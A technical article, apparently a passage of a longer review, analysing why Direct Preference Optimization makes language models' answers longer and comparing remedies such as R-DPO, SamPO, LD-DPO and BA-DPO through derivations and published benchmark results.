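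At the start, a long chosen answer receives the larger update because it has more tokens. Once its reward is inflated, the shorter chosen answer receives the larger update, despite having half as many. The token count therefore supports the conclusion of Lu and colleagues, but the overestimated reward works against it. Longer chosen answers gain weight only when the log-ratios are negative and the sum therefore makes their rewards too low.

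Even then, the weight mostly corrects an imbalance. If annotators prefer the longer of two answers exactly half the time, the loss is lowest when the policy's odds between the two match the reference model's. When training has lowered the long answer's probability more than the short one's, the larger weight moves the odds back toward the reference model's.

At least in the early updates, summing over tokens amplifies a length difference already in the data but does not favor long answers on its own. At the start of training, all pairs have equal weight, so swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a pair exactly reverses its gradient. If longer answers win half the comparisons and length is unrelated to content, the pushes toward and away from length cancel. Raheja and Pochhi likewise write that the gradient encourages verbosity if chosen answers are *systematically* longer.

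### Whether DPO pushes harder on improbable answers

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different explanation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers, $\pi_w = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\pi_l = \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. In the notation used here, the results are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_l}, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_w}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_l}\right| = \frac{\pi_l}{\pi_w}$$

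The loss is thus more sensitive to the less probable answer. Long answers are usually less probable, since each added token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that when the chosen answer is longer, DPO mainly raises its probability. When the rejected answer is longer, DPO mainly lowers that answer's probability, which does not necessarily make the shorter chosen answer more likely. Over many pairs, the model would therefore learn to write long answers but not short ones.

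The derivation builds on *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper without experiments. That paper used a similar ratio to argue that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of chosen ones. Yan and colleagues and *InfoPO* (2025) make related arguments.

The derivatives are correct, but they do not describe what training does. If every token in the example had a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about $10^{60}$ times as sensitive to the probability of the 400-token answer as to that of the 200-token one. No training run shows an imbalance of that size. The reason is that training changes the model's parameters, and an answer's probability responds to them in proportion to its own size:

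$$\nabla_\theta \pi_w = \pi_w\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_w$$

In the chain rule, this factor $\pi_w$ cancels the $1/\pi_w$ in the derivative of the loss. The same happens for the rejected answer. Taking derivatives with respect to log-probabilities gives the result directly:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_w} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_l} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

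The gradients of the loss with respect to the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities are equal in size, whatever the answers' lengths. Suppose the chosen answer has a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen answer's probability by 1% of its value adds 0.00001, and lowering the rejected answer's by 1% removes 0.001, yet both changes reduce the loss by almost the same amount because the loss responds to relative changes. Yan and colleagues also report in an appendix that the token-level gradients of chosen and rejected answers are of similar scale. The gradients do differ in size when taken with respect to the probabilities themselves, but Raheja and Pochhi state this asymmetry for log-probabilities, where it does not exist.

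Liu and colleagues also measured how strongly length affects the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities on UltraFeedback. Leaving out the excess tokens of a longer chosen answer raised the gap by an average of 19.7 for Llama2-13B-Chat and 18.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Leaving out those of a longer rejected answer lowered it by 14.0 and 13.7, respectively. These changes are large, but they are in the log-probabilities before DPO subtracts those of the reference model. At the start of training the reference model has the same gap, so the subtraction removes it entirely.

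Improbable *tokens* do receive somewhat larger updates. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 minus its probability, so it is 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1, and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9. This derivative never exceeds 1 and doesn't depend on the answer's length.

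There is also some truth in the idea that DPO may suppress a long rejected answer without promoting the short chosen one. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small training step of size $\eta$ on a single pair changes the chosen answer's log-probability by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

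The chosen answer loses probability if its gradient overlaps too much with that of the rejected answer. A longer rejected answer usually has a larger gradient, so it takes less similarity to cause a loss. Assume again that all tokens have gradients of equal size. With 200 chosen tokens and 400 rejected ones, the chosen answer loses probability when the cosine similarity between the two answers' gradients exceeds a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on how far the token gradients within each answer align. With the lengths swapped, the chosen answer always gains from its own pair, even if the two gradients point in the same direction. This calculation ignores the influence of other pairs, but it suggests that short chosen answers are at greater risk of losing probability. Liu and colleagues describe the same asymmetry using reciprocal probabilities, while this calculation derives it from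 the number of tokens.

### Training only on longer or only on shorter winners

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of length by extracting two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B with plain DPO separately on each subset and on the full dataset of about 61,000 pairs. They then evaluated the resulting models on five benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (instructions that a program can check), PiQA (everyday physics), MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

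| Training data | GSM8K | IFEval | PiQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.56 | 37.17 | 81.39 | 55.53 | 33.78 | 49.69 |
| Chosen answer longer | 41.24 | 37.89 | 81.28 | 55.86 | 38.68 | 50.99 |
| Chosen answer shorter | 34.50 | 6.00 | 77.09 | 54.87 | 30.48 | 40.59 |
| All pairs | 42.61 | 43.76 | 81.77 | 55.85 | 35.86 | 51.97 |

Training on shorter winners was worse than no training. About two thirds of the drop in the average comes from IFEval, where the score fell from 37.17 to 6.00. Some IFEval instructions set a minimum length, such as more than 400 words, and a model that has learned to be brief will fail those. But such instructions are only part of the benchmark, and the model also lost six points in mathematics, so the damage was probably more general.

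Lu and colleagues had expected that without longer winners the model would learn from differences in content. They attribute the collapse to DPO underestimating the reward of short chosen answers. But the shorter answer always wins in this subset, so length perfectly predicts the winner, and even an algorithm with no length bias of its own could learn from these pairs to write as little as possible. The selection may also have changed the content. A short answer often wins because the longer one contains a mistake or because the prompt calls for brevity, and neither reason applies equally to the other subset.

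The full dataset's lead over the longer-winner subset is also hard to interpret because it is only about one point and the full dataset has more than twice as many pairs. Lu and colleagues attribute the subset's lower score to overestimated rewards, but less training data could have the same effect.

The way plain DPO counts tokens must also have contributed to the collapse. When Lu and colleagues trained on the same shorter-winner subset with SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from each answer, the model scored about as well as the starting model.

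The number of terms in the gradient may explain this. When the chosen answer is always shorter, every update lowers the probability of more tokens than it raises. Raising the probability of a good answer's tokens trains the model to write them, much as supervised fine-tuning does, but lowering the probability of a bad answer's tokens doesn't determine which tokens become more likely instead. Short chosen answers are also the most likely to lose probability along with the rejected ones. When the chosen answer is always longer, each update raises the probability of more tokens than it lowers, and training is safer.

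### How much comes from the annotators

A collapse on one-sided data does not show how much the token sum contributes to verbosity on ordinary data, but a more recent experiment in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) comes closer. It used MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four human annotators. The annotators preferred the longer answer about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. DPO lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 289 to 385 tokens, and those of an 8-billion-parameter model from 310 to 378.

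Ferrara and colleagues then kept the token sum and changed the model of the annotators. When only one answer in a pair counted as long, they added a learned bias term to the margin, so that the annotators' general preference for length could explain part of the choice. Pairs that this bias already explains get less weight, and pairs in which the shorter answer won get more. This removed about half of the lengthening in both models. SamPO, which equalizes the token counts but leaves the annotators' bias in place, did not shorten the answers, which averaged 421 tokens in the smaller model, more than under DPO, and 383 in the larger one. SamPO had shortened answers in some of Lu and colleagues' runs, so its effect varies with the model and data. On MultiPref, at least, unequal token counts cannot be the main cause of the extra length.

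Another result from the same experiment suggests that bias in the labels does not fully explain why answers grew longer. The annotators favored answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, about as strongly as they favored long ones, yet DPO hardly changed how often the models used it. In the smaller model, the share of formatted answers, adjusted for length, rose from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs, while the answers became a third longer. If equal biases in the labels had equal effects, formatting should also have increased noticeably. A share of answers and a token count are not directly comparable, but DPO may amplify length more easily because length affects the number of tokens in the sum.

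## Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss

Park and colleagues correct for length by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every token, then rederiving DPO with the reduced reward. The resulting method, R-DPO, uses the DPO loss with one added term, which depends only on the lengths of the two answers.

### Deriving R-DPO

Let $\alpha$ be the penalty per token. The objective from reinforcement learning becomes

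$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The solution of the original problem works for any reward, so $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ can take the place of $r(x,y)$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is 0.951, which compounds to about 1/22,000 over 200 tokens.

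Taking logarithms and solving for the reward moves the penalty to the other side of the equation, where its sign changes:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last step puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. As in DPO, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because both answers share a prompt. The length terms cancel only if the answers are equally long. With $m$ for the ordinary DPO margin, the loss is

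$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

### Why the penalty has a plus sign

The length term has a plus sign, so a longer chosen answer makes the expression inside $\sigma$ larger. The sign is correct because that expression predicts which answer the annotator will choose, and annotators choose according to $r$, which includes any preference they have for length. The policy is trained toward $r - \alpha|y|$, so predicting the annotators' choices from it requires adding the length term back.

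When the preferred answer is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. The policy has more to learn when the preferred answer is shorter, because the length term then counts toward the rejected answer.

The effect is clearest at the point where training would settle. Suppose two answers are equally good, one is $\Delta L$ tokens longer, and annotators pick the longer one with probability $p$. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals $p$, which requires

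$$\beta\,\Delta h = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \alpha\,\Delta L$$

where $\Delta h$ is the log-ratio of the longer answer minus that of the shorter one. If annotators are indifferent to length, $p$ is one half and the logarithm is zero. DPO then leaves the odds between the two answers where the reference model has them, and R-DPO shifts them toward the shorter answer. With a minus sign in the loss, the shift would go toward the longer one.

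That minus sign appears in a table of loss functions in the first version of *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), and also in *AlphaDPO* (2024) and *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), starts from the correct objective but subtracts $\alpha|y|$ when solving for the reward, where the algebra requires adding it. It then concludes that the gradient grows when the preferred answer is longer. That follows from the formula as printed, but R-DPO is meant to do the reverse. The printed formulas don't show what the code computed, so it is unclear whether the error affected any published R-DPO scores.

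### The effect on the gradient

R-DPO keeps the direction of each pair's update and changes only its weight, to $\beta\,\sigma\big(-m - \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for every pair.

In the running example of a 400-token and a 200-token answer, an $\alpha$ of 0.005 makes the length term 0.005 × 200 = 1.0. With a log-ratio of 0.05 per token, the DPO margin is +1.0 when the longer answer won and −1.0 when the shorter one did. The length term takes these values to +2.0 and −2.0. The table gives the weights without the factor $\beta$:

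| Log-ratio per token | Longer answer | DPO | R-DPO | R-DPO with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | Chosen | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 0 (start of training) | Rejected | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| +0.05 | Chosen | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| +0.05 | Rejected | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.500 |

R-DPO differs from DPO from the first update, which matters because much of the lengthening happens early. Suppose that the longer answer wins 73% of comparisons like this one. Out of every 100 pairs, the 73 in which the longer answer wins start with a weight of 0.269 each, and the 27 in which the shorter answer wins start with a weight of 0.731 each. The two groups have almost exactly the same total weight, so the pushes toward and away from length cancel, provided that length is unrelated to content.

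In the lower half of the table, the minus sign gives both pairs a weight of 0.5, so training does not correct the policy's bias toward the longer answer. If annotators were indifferent to length, training with the minus sign would converge to exactly this policy, whose odds of producing the longer answer rather than the shorter one are 22,000 times those of the reference model. The minus sign may look plausible because it seems to undo the longer answer's inflated reward.

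### Choosing alpha

The formula for the settling point also implies that the penalty exactly cancels annotators' preference for length when $\alpha\,\Delta L$ equals the log-odds that they choose the longer of two equally good answers, where $\Delta L$ is the difference in tokens. If $\alpha$ is larger than this, the model learns to prefer shorter answers.

This reading helps with a problem in the R-DPO paper, which reports its settings inconsistently. For the dialogues, $\alpha$ is 0.005 or 0.01 in most passages, but 0.1 in the plot of training progress and 0.05 next to the sample answers. For the summaries, it is 0.05 in one section, 0.2 and 0.5 in the next, and 0.02 and 0.05 in an appendix. The paper also attributes its best results to runs with a $\beta$ of 0.05 and 0.01, although the only values tested were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

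The smaller alphas make more sense. The chosen dialogue answers have a standard deviation of 74 tokens, so with an $\alpha$ of 0.01 the penalty for one standard deviation of extra length is 0.74. For the summaries, the standard deviation is 13.9 tokens, and an $\alpha$ of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.70. Both correspond to annotators who pick the longer of two equally good answers about two times in three. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 on the summaries would mean that they pick the shorter one about once in a thousand times. Most likely, 0.2 and 0.5 are misprints for 0.02 and 0.05, the 0.1 is a misprint for 0.01, and the beta of 0.01 should be 0.1.

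A good $\alpha$ for one dataset can therefore be far too strong for another with longer answers. Ferrara and colleagues call 0.02 the published value, but the original experiments used it for Reddit summaries of fewer than 40 tokens. When they used it on MultiPref, whose answers run to hundreds of tokens, the model's average answer fell from 295 tokens before preference training to 138. They then lowered $\alpha$ to 0.005. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), the best value on validation data was 0.003.

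| Alpha | Where it occurs | Length term for 200 extra tokens | Assumed win rate of the longer answer at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* | 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.005 | Park and colleagues (dialogues), Ferrara and colleagues | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0.01 | Park and colleagues (dialogues) | 2.0 | 88% |
| 0.02 | Ferrara and colleagues (collapsed run) | 4.0 | 98% |

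### Shorter answers at a similar win rate

With the penalty, Park and colleagues' Pythia models still wrote slightly longer answers than the fine-tuned starting model, but the distribution of lengths was close to the starting model's and no longer extended far beyond the lengths in the data. Park and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the chosen answers in the dataset. At a given beta, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on the dialogues and slightly lowered it on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. With 256 prompts, a 90% confidence interval around a win rate of 50% extends about five percentage points in each direction, so the experiment could not have detected small differences.

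R-DPO's gains are larger when it is compared with plain DPO models whose answers are about as long. R-DPO models with a small beta had win rates close to 20% higher on the dialogues and close to 15% higher on the summaries than plain DPO models with a beta of 0.5, and these differences were significant.

This comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect on quality, because the plain DPO models had also stayed closer to the reference model and had probably learned less of everything. It does show that a developer who wants short answers loses less by penalizing length than by raising beta. GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, so a model that holds its win rate at equal beta while writing much less has probably improved in other respects. However, the paper names two different versions of GPT-4 as the judge, and the size of this bias may differ between them.

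Shorter answers are not always more accurate. In the dialogue about renting a truck, the R-DPO model's output stays on the subject, but it twice includes a requirement that renters have at least 2.5 years of driving experience, a figure that looks invented.

The effect was much smaller on Phi-2. The penalty shortened the average MT-Bench answer from 276 to 269 tokens, and the score barely changed, from 6.48 to 6.50. Only second-turn answers became shorter on average, and their score fell from 5.81 to 5.71. First-turn answers became three tokens longer, and their score rose from 7.14 to 7.29. The stated $\alpha$ of 0.05 should have had a drastic effect on answers of this length, so it may be another misprint, this time for 0.005.

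### Penalizing length in repeated rounds

Liu and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model became so verbose over three rounds of DPO, proposed a length penalty as the remedy. Their method, iterative length-regularized DPO (iLR-DPO), keeps the usual loop, in which a reward model ranks the current model's own answers and the previous round's model serves as the reference, but trains on the resulting pairs with the R-DPO loss. They set $\alpha$ to 0.02 and left the penalty out of the first round. An idealized calculation shows how the rounds combine. If every round reached its optimum and the reward stayed the same, three rounds would give

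$$\pi_3(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(3r(x,y) - 2\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

A single round of R-DPO with a third of the beta and two thirds of the alpha would give the same result. Repeated rounds therefore act like a smaller beta, which made answers longer in the Pythia experiments. Later rounds need the penalty too, or the growing weight of the reward would overwhelm it.

The penalized model reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% on AlpacaEval 2, about level with the benchmark's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Three rounds without the penalty had given 45.5%. But on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, a single round of ordinary DPO scored higher than either iterative version, so the extra rounds did not help there.

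Chen and colleagues subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the implicit reward when they rank a model's answers, then train on the resulting pairs with the unmodified DPO loss. The minus sign is correct here because the penalized reward directly determines which answer is chosen. They pick the $\alpha$ that brings the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. They can search for this value using only existing answers, whereas tuning $\alpha$ in the R-DPO loss requires a new training run for every value.

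### Learning the size of the bias from the labels

R-DPO requires the developer to guess how strongly annotators favor length. BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, estimates this during training. The developer declares an attribute, such as being long, and $\delta(y)$ is 1 for an answer that has it and 0 for one that does not. Annotator $k$ has a bias $\theta_k$ toward the attribute, and the loss is

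$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m + \theta_k\,(\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

The bias term takes the place of R-DPO's length term and has a plus sign for the same reason. Gradient descent adjusts $\theta_k$ together with the policy, raising it when annotator $k$ picks long answers more often than the loss predicts and lowering it when the annotator picks them less often. If both answers are long or neither is, the term is zero and the pair trains the model exactly as in DPO.

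For MultiPref, an answer counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. This gives a bias of fixed size, whereas R-DPO's term doubles when the gap in tokens doubles. A fixed size fits the data better. When one answer was at least 1.25 times as long as the other, the longer one won with log-odds of 0.91, and for minimum ratios of 1.5, 2 and 3, the log-odds were 0.99, 1.04 and 1.05. Annotators evidently favored longer answers, but hardly more so when they were at least three times as long. A penalty proportional to the gap in length can match that preference at only one gap and will overcorrect at larger ones.

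### What votes cannot determine

Estimating the bias from votes runs into a basic limit, which Ferrara and colleagues state as a theorem. Take any reward and any set of biases that fit the votes. Then add a constant $c$ to the reward of every long answer and subtract $c$ from every annotator's bias. With $\Delta\delta = \delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)$, the prediction for each vote becomes

$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) + c\,\Delta\delta + (\theta_k - c)\,\Delta\delta \;=\; r(y_w) - r(y_l) + \theta_k\,\Delta\delta$$

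The predicted choices are the same for every value of $c$, so no number of votes can determine which value is right. Annotators would make the same choices whether long answers are really better or every annotator is equally biased toward them.

The theorem also shows that the loss is convex in the rewards and biases jointly, and that any given vote has the same probability under all of its minimizers. If shared comparisons between long and short answers link all the annotators, directly or through others, the votes determine the rewards and biases up to the constant $c$ and reward shifts that are equal for both answers in a pair, which DPO cannot detect either.

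Suppose that, between equally good answers, one annotator picks the longer one 80% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. Their log-odds of picking the longer answer are 1.39 and 0.41. We can infer from the votes that their biases differ by 0.98, but not whether the second annotator is slightly biased or unbiased, because the other 0.41 could be a real advantage of longer answers.

The choice of $c$ strongly affects the policy. Moving $c$ from the biases into the reward multiplies the policy's odds of writing the long version by $e^{c/\beta}$, which is about 20,000 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 0.99$. The same algebra applies to R-DPO with $|y|$ in place of $\delta$, so votes alone cannot determine the right $\alpha$ either.

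In practice, the training process determines how much of the annotators' shared preference is learned by the biases and how much by the policy. The policy starts as the reference model, with all biases at zero. The bias parameters have a much higher learning rate than the policy, so they learn the shared preference first, and the policy keeps roughly the reference model's tendency toward the attribute. When Ferrara and colleagues gave each of MultiPref's 227 annotators a separate bias with no shared component, each parameter learned from few votes and changed slowly. The policy then learned most of the preference, and the method removed only 17% of the extra length. Assigning the votes to random annotators removed 16%, so knowing who had cast each vote made almost no difference.

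They also tested BA-DPO on data with a known bias. They added signatures to answers from UltraFeedback, and 60 simulated annotators favored certain groups of names. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's probability of signing with a woman's name rose from 50% to 96% under DPO, but only to about 55% under BA-DPO. Across two models and two attributes, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO produced. This share depends on the learning rates, as the theorem would suggest. In one test, quadrupling the policy's learning rate lowered it from 93% to 72%, although the estimated bias hardly changed.

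### Results on MultiPref

The MultiPref experiment compares R-DPO, SamPO and BA-DPO on the votes of real annotators, with three runs per method. Ferrara and colleagues measured answer length and how well each model's implicit reward predicts held-out votes. The gap in the table is the reward's accuracy on pairs with one long answer minus its accuracy on the other pairs. A large positive gap means the model has learned to predict votes from length. The last column shows the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model's scores from the judge, a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters.

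| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap in points, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap in points, 8B | Judge's score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – | 4.85 |
| DPO | 385 | +12.6 | 378 | +9.5 | 6.52 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for all annotators | 341 | +1.9 | 344 | +3.4 | 6.10 |
| BA-DPO, shared bias plus individual deviations | 335 | +0.1 | 347 | +4.6 | 6.10 |
| R-DPO, alpha 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 | 5.73 |
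| SamPO | 421 | +8.8 | 383 | +6.1 | 6.70 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the tokens that DPO had added (96 in the smaller model, 68 in the larger) and closed most of the gap. A third model, Mistral-7B, gave a similar result, though with wide variation between runs. Some of the remaining length may come from pairs that the method doesn't adjust because neither answer is 1.5 times as long as the other, which was the case in 41% of the judgments. Some may be legitimate, if the longer answers won partly on merit. All the answers were cut off at 512 tokens, so the averages may understate how much the most verbose models would have written.

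R-DPO removed more of the added length, 77% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. Ferrara and colleagues object that its negative gap shows an inverted bias, a preference for the shorter answer. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because in the experiment with names, a model they had adjusted to choose evenly between the groups also had a gap of about −5 points. But in a separate run of the smaller model, R-DPO correctly predicted only 46.9% of the votes on pairs with one long answer. The longer answer wins about 73% of such votes, so accuracy below 50% does point to a preference for the shorter one. The preference was slight, and the model's answers were still somewhat longer than the reference model's.

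With an $\alpha$ of 0.02, the inversion was nearly complete. Accuracy on those pairs fell to 28.7%, close to the 27% that always picking the shorter answer would score. The length-adjusted share of answers with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO. Suppressing length had apparently strengthened formatting, another feature that annotators like.

For the larger model, the judge's ranking of the methods in the table exactly matches their order by answer length, from the reference model up to SamPO, so BA-DPO's lower score may be due only to its shorter answers. For the smaller model, the trained models' scores were too close together to rank.

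One comparison in the larger model largely avoids this problem. R-DPO's answers were only eight tokens longer than the reference model's, but the judge scored them 0.88 higher, slightly more than half of DPO's gain of 1.67. Unless the eight extra tokens explain that increase, at least half of DPO's gain with this judge did not depend on longer answers.

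## Counting the same number of tokens from both answers

R-DPO keeps the implicit reward unchanged and adds a term to offset length. Other methods change the reward itself so that a longer answer's extra tokens contribute less to it. Lu and colleagues' SamPO samples tokens at random from the longer answer, taking only as many as the shorter one has. Liu and colleagues argued that DPO has a stronger effect on improbable answers. They proposed LD-DPO, which gives the longer answer's extra tokens less weight.

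### How SamPO works

SamPO processes each preference pair in four steps:

1. Compute the log-ratio of every token in both answers, as in DPO.
2. Take the length of the shorter answer, $T = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$.
3. Draw $T$ tokens at random from each answer, with the same chance for every token.
4. Sum the log-ratios of the drawn tokens and apply the DPO loss to the difference.

With $\rho_t(y)$ for the log-ratio of token $t$, and $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the two sets of drawn positions, the margin is

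$$m_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \rho_t(y_w) - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \rho_t(y_l), \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = T$$

If no token can be drawn twice, the sample includes every token of the shorter answer and leaves out tokens only from the longer one. Both models still process both answers in full, because each token's probability depends on everything before it, and sampling only affects which log-ratios are summed.

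In the running example, SamPO draws 200 of the long answer's 400 tokens. Each answer then has a reward of 0.1 × 200 × 0.05 = 1.0, and the margin is zero whichever answer won. Real log-ratios vary from token to token, so the margin is zero only on average. In general, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[m_{\text{SamPO}}] = \beta\, T\, \big(a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big)$$

where $a(y)$ is again the average log-ratio per token. The part of the DPO margin that came from the difference in length has gone. The gradient is balanced too, with 200 tokens pushing up and 200 pushing down.

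Drawing tokens at random makes the margin noisier. If the log-ratios in the long answer have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin in the example also has a standard deviation of about 0.5 from one draw to the next. A change of one standard deviation in either direction moves the predicted preference from 50% to 38% or 62%.

Sampling also selects tokens without regard to their content. If the long answer lost because of one wrong number, a random sample of half its tokens has a 50% chance of missing that number, and there is a one in eight chance that fresh samples in three epochs all miss it. The loss also no longer compares the probabilities of whole answers, so the derivation that links DPO to reward maximization does not carry over.

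### Sampling, averaging and selecting

Lu and colleagues considered the simpler remedy of dividing each answer's log-ratio by its length and multiplying by the mean length of the two answers. They preferred sampling because averaging removes the variation between tokens. They also tried taking the top-ranked tokens instead of random ones. The table gives their results for Tulu2-13B, trained on UltraFeedback. The benchmark average covers the same five tests as before.

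| Variant | Benchmark average | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Tokens, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.80 | 15.0% | 372 |
| SamPO | 52.99 | 17.6% | 339 |
| Averaging, rescaled | 52.40 | 14.5% | 283 |
| Top-ranked tokens | 52.25 | 14.3% | 341 |

Averaging produced the shortest answers but a lower win rate than sampling. The variation between tokens may not explain the lower win rate, because averaging also changes the scale of the margin. The averaged margin equals SamPO's expected margin, except that it is scaled by the mean length of the two answers instead of the shorter length (300 instead of 200 in the example). This has the same effect as a larger beta on pairs of unequal length. Selecting the top-ranked tokens gave answers as long as SamPO's, so length cannot explain that method's lower score.

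The random draws seem to matter little. Three runs of an iterative version of SamPO with different seeds, all trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave average lengths of 372 to 378 tokens and benchmark averages of 65.6 to 65.8.

### Short winners and answer length under SamPO

SamPO succeeds most clearly on the subset of UltraFeedback where the chosen answer is always shorter. Plain DPO collapsed on this subset. The starting model averaged 49.69 on the benchmarks and scored 37.17 on IFEval.

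| Training data | Average, DPO | Average, SamPO | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 50.99 | 50.75 | 37.89 | 38.01 |
| Chosen answer shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 | 6.00 | 33.93 |
| All pairs | 51.97 | 52.81 | 43.76 | 44.12 |

The surplus of rejected tokens must therefore have caused most of the collapse. But SamPO did not make the subset useful, because the average score only returned to its starting level and IFEval stayed three points below its own. On the full dataset, almost all of SamPO's lead comes from TruthfulQA.

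SamPO's effect on length is less uniform. Over three epochs, Lu and colleagues found that DPO's answers to AlpacaEval 2 kept getting longer, while SamPO's length stayed stable as its scores rose. That stable length could still differ from the original model's. Tulu2-13B's answers started at 262 tokens, and SamPO added 77 tokens where DPO added 110. SamPO shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers from 421 tokens to 375, while DPO left their length unchanged.

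With the small Pythia model, SamPO produced shorter answers than DPO on the dialogues, averaging 113 tokens against 250, but longer ones on the Reddit summaries, averaging 70 against 54. It later made answers longer on MultiPref too.

A smaller beta, which lets the model move further from the reference model, gave longer answers in the Pythia experiments with DPO but shorter ones when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with SamPO. After one epoch of SamPO, Llama's answers averaged 424 tokens with a beta of 0.5, 420 with 0.1 and 317 with 0.01. The length-controlled win rate rose from 26.7% to 33.1% as beta fell from 0.5 to 0.01. Once the loss no longer counts surplus tokens, how the model departs from the reference model may depend more on the preferences in the data.

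### LD-DPO: less weight for the surplus

LD-DPO splits the longer answer at the point where the shorter one ends. Tokens up to that point count in full. Beyond it, LD-DPO raises each token's probability to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in R-DPO:

$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_{t=T+1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha}$$

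Taking logarithms turns $\alpha$ into a multiplier on the log-probability of each surplus token. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $\alpha = 0$ ignores the surplus tokens. The shorter answer has no surplus tokens, so its log-probability is unchanged.

Liu and colleagues write this formula for the policy only. If the reference model's likelihood is modified in the same way, LD-DPO multiplies the log-ratio of every surplus token by $\alpha$, and all margins start at zero, as in DPO. If it is not, the longer answer starts with a bonus, because a power below 1 makes its likelihood under the policy larger than its likelihood under the reference model.

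For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the group measured log-probability shifts of 18.4 when the chosen answer is longer and 13.7 when the rejected answer is longer, which indicate the rough size of this bonus. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the starting margins would be about +0.9 and −0.7, respectively. Pairs with a longer chosen answer would then start with a weight of about 0.28, and pairs with a longer rejected answer with about 0.66, instead of 0.5 each. Training would therefore favor shorter answers from the first step, much as R-DPO does.

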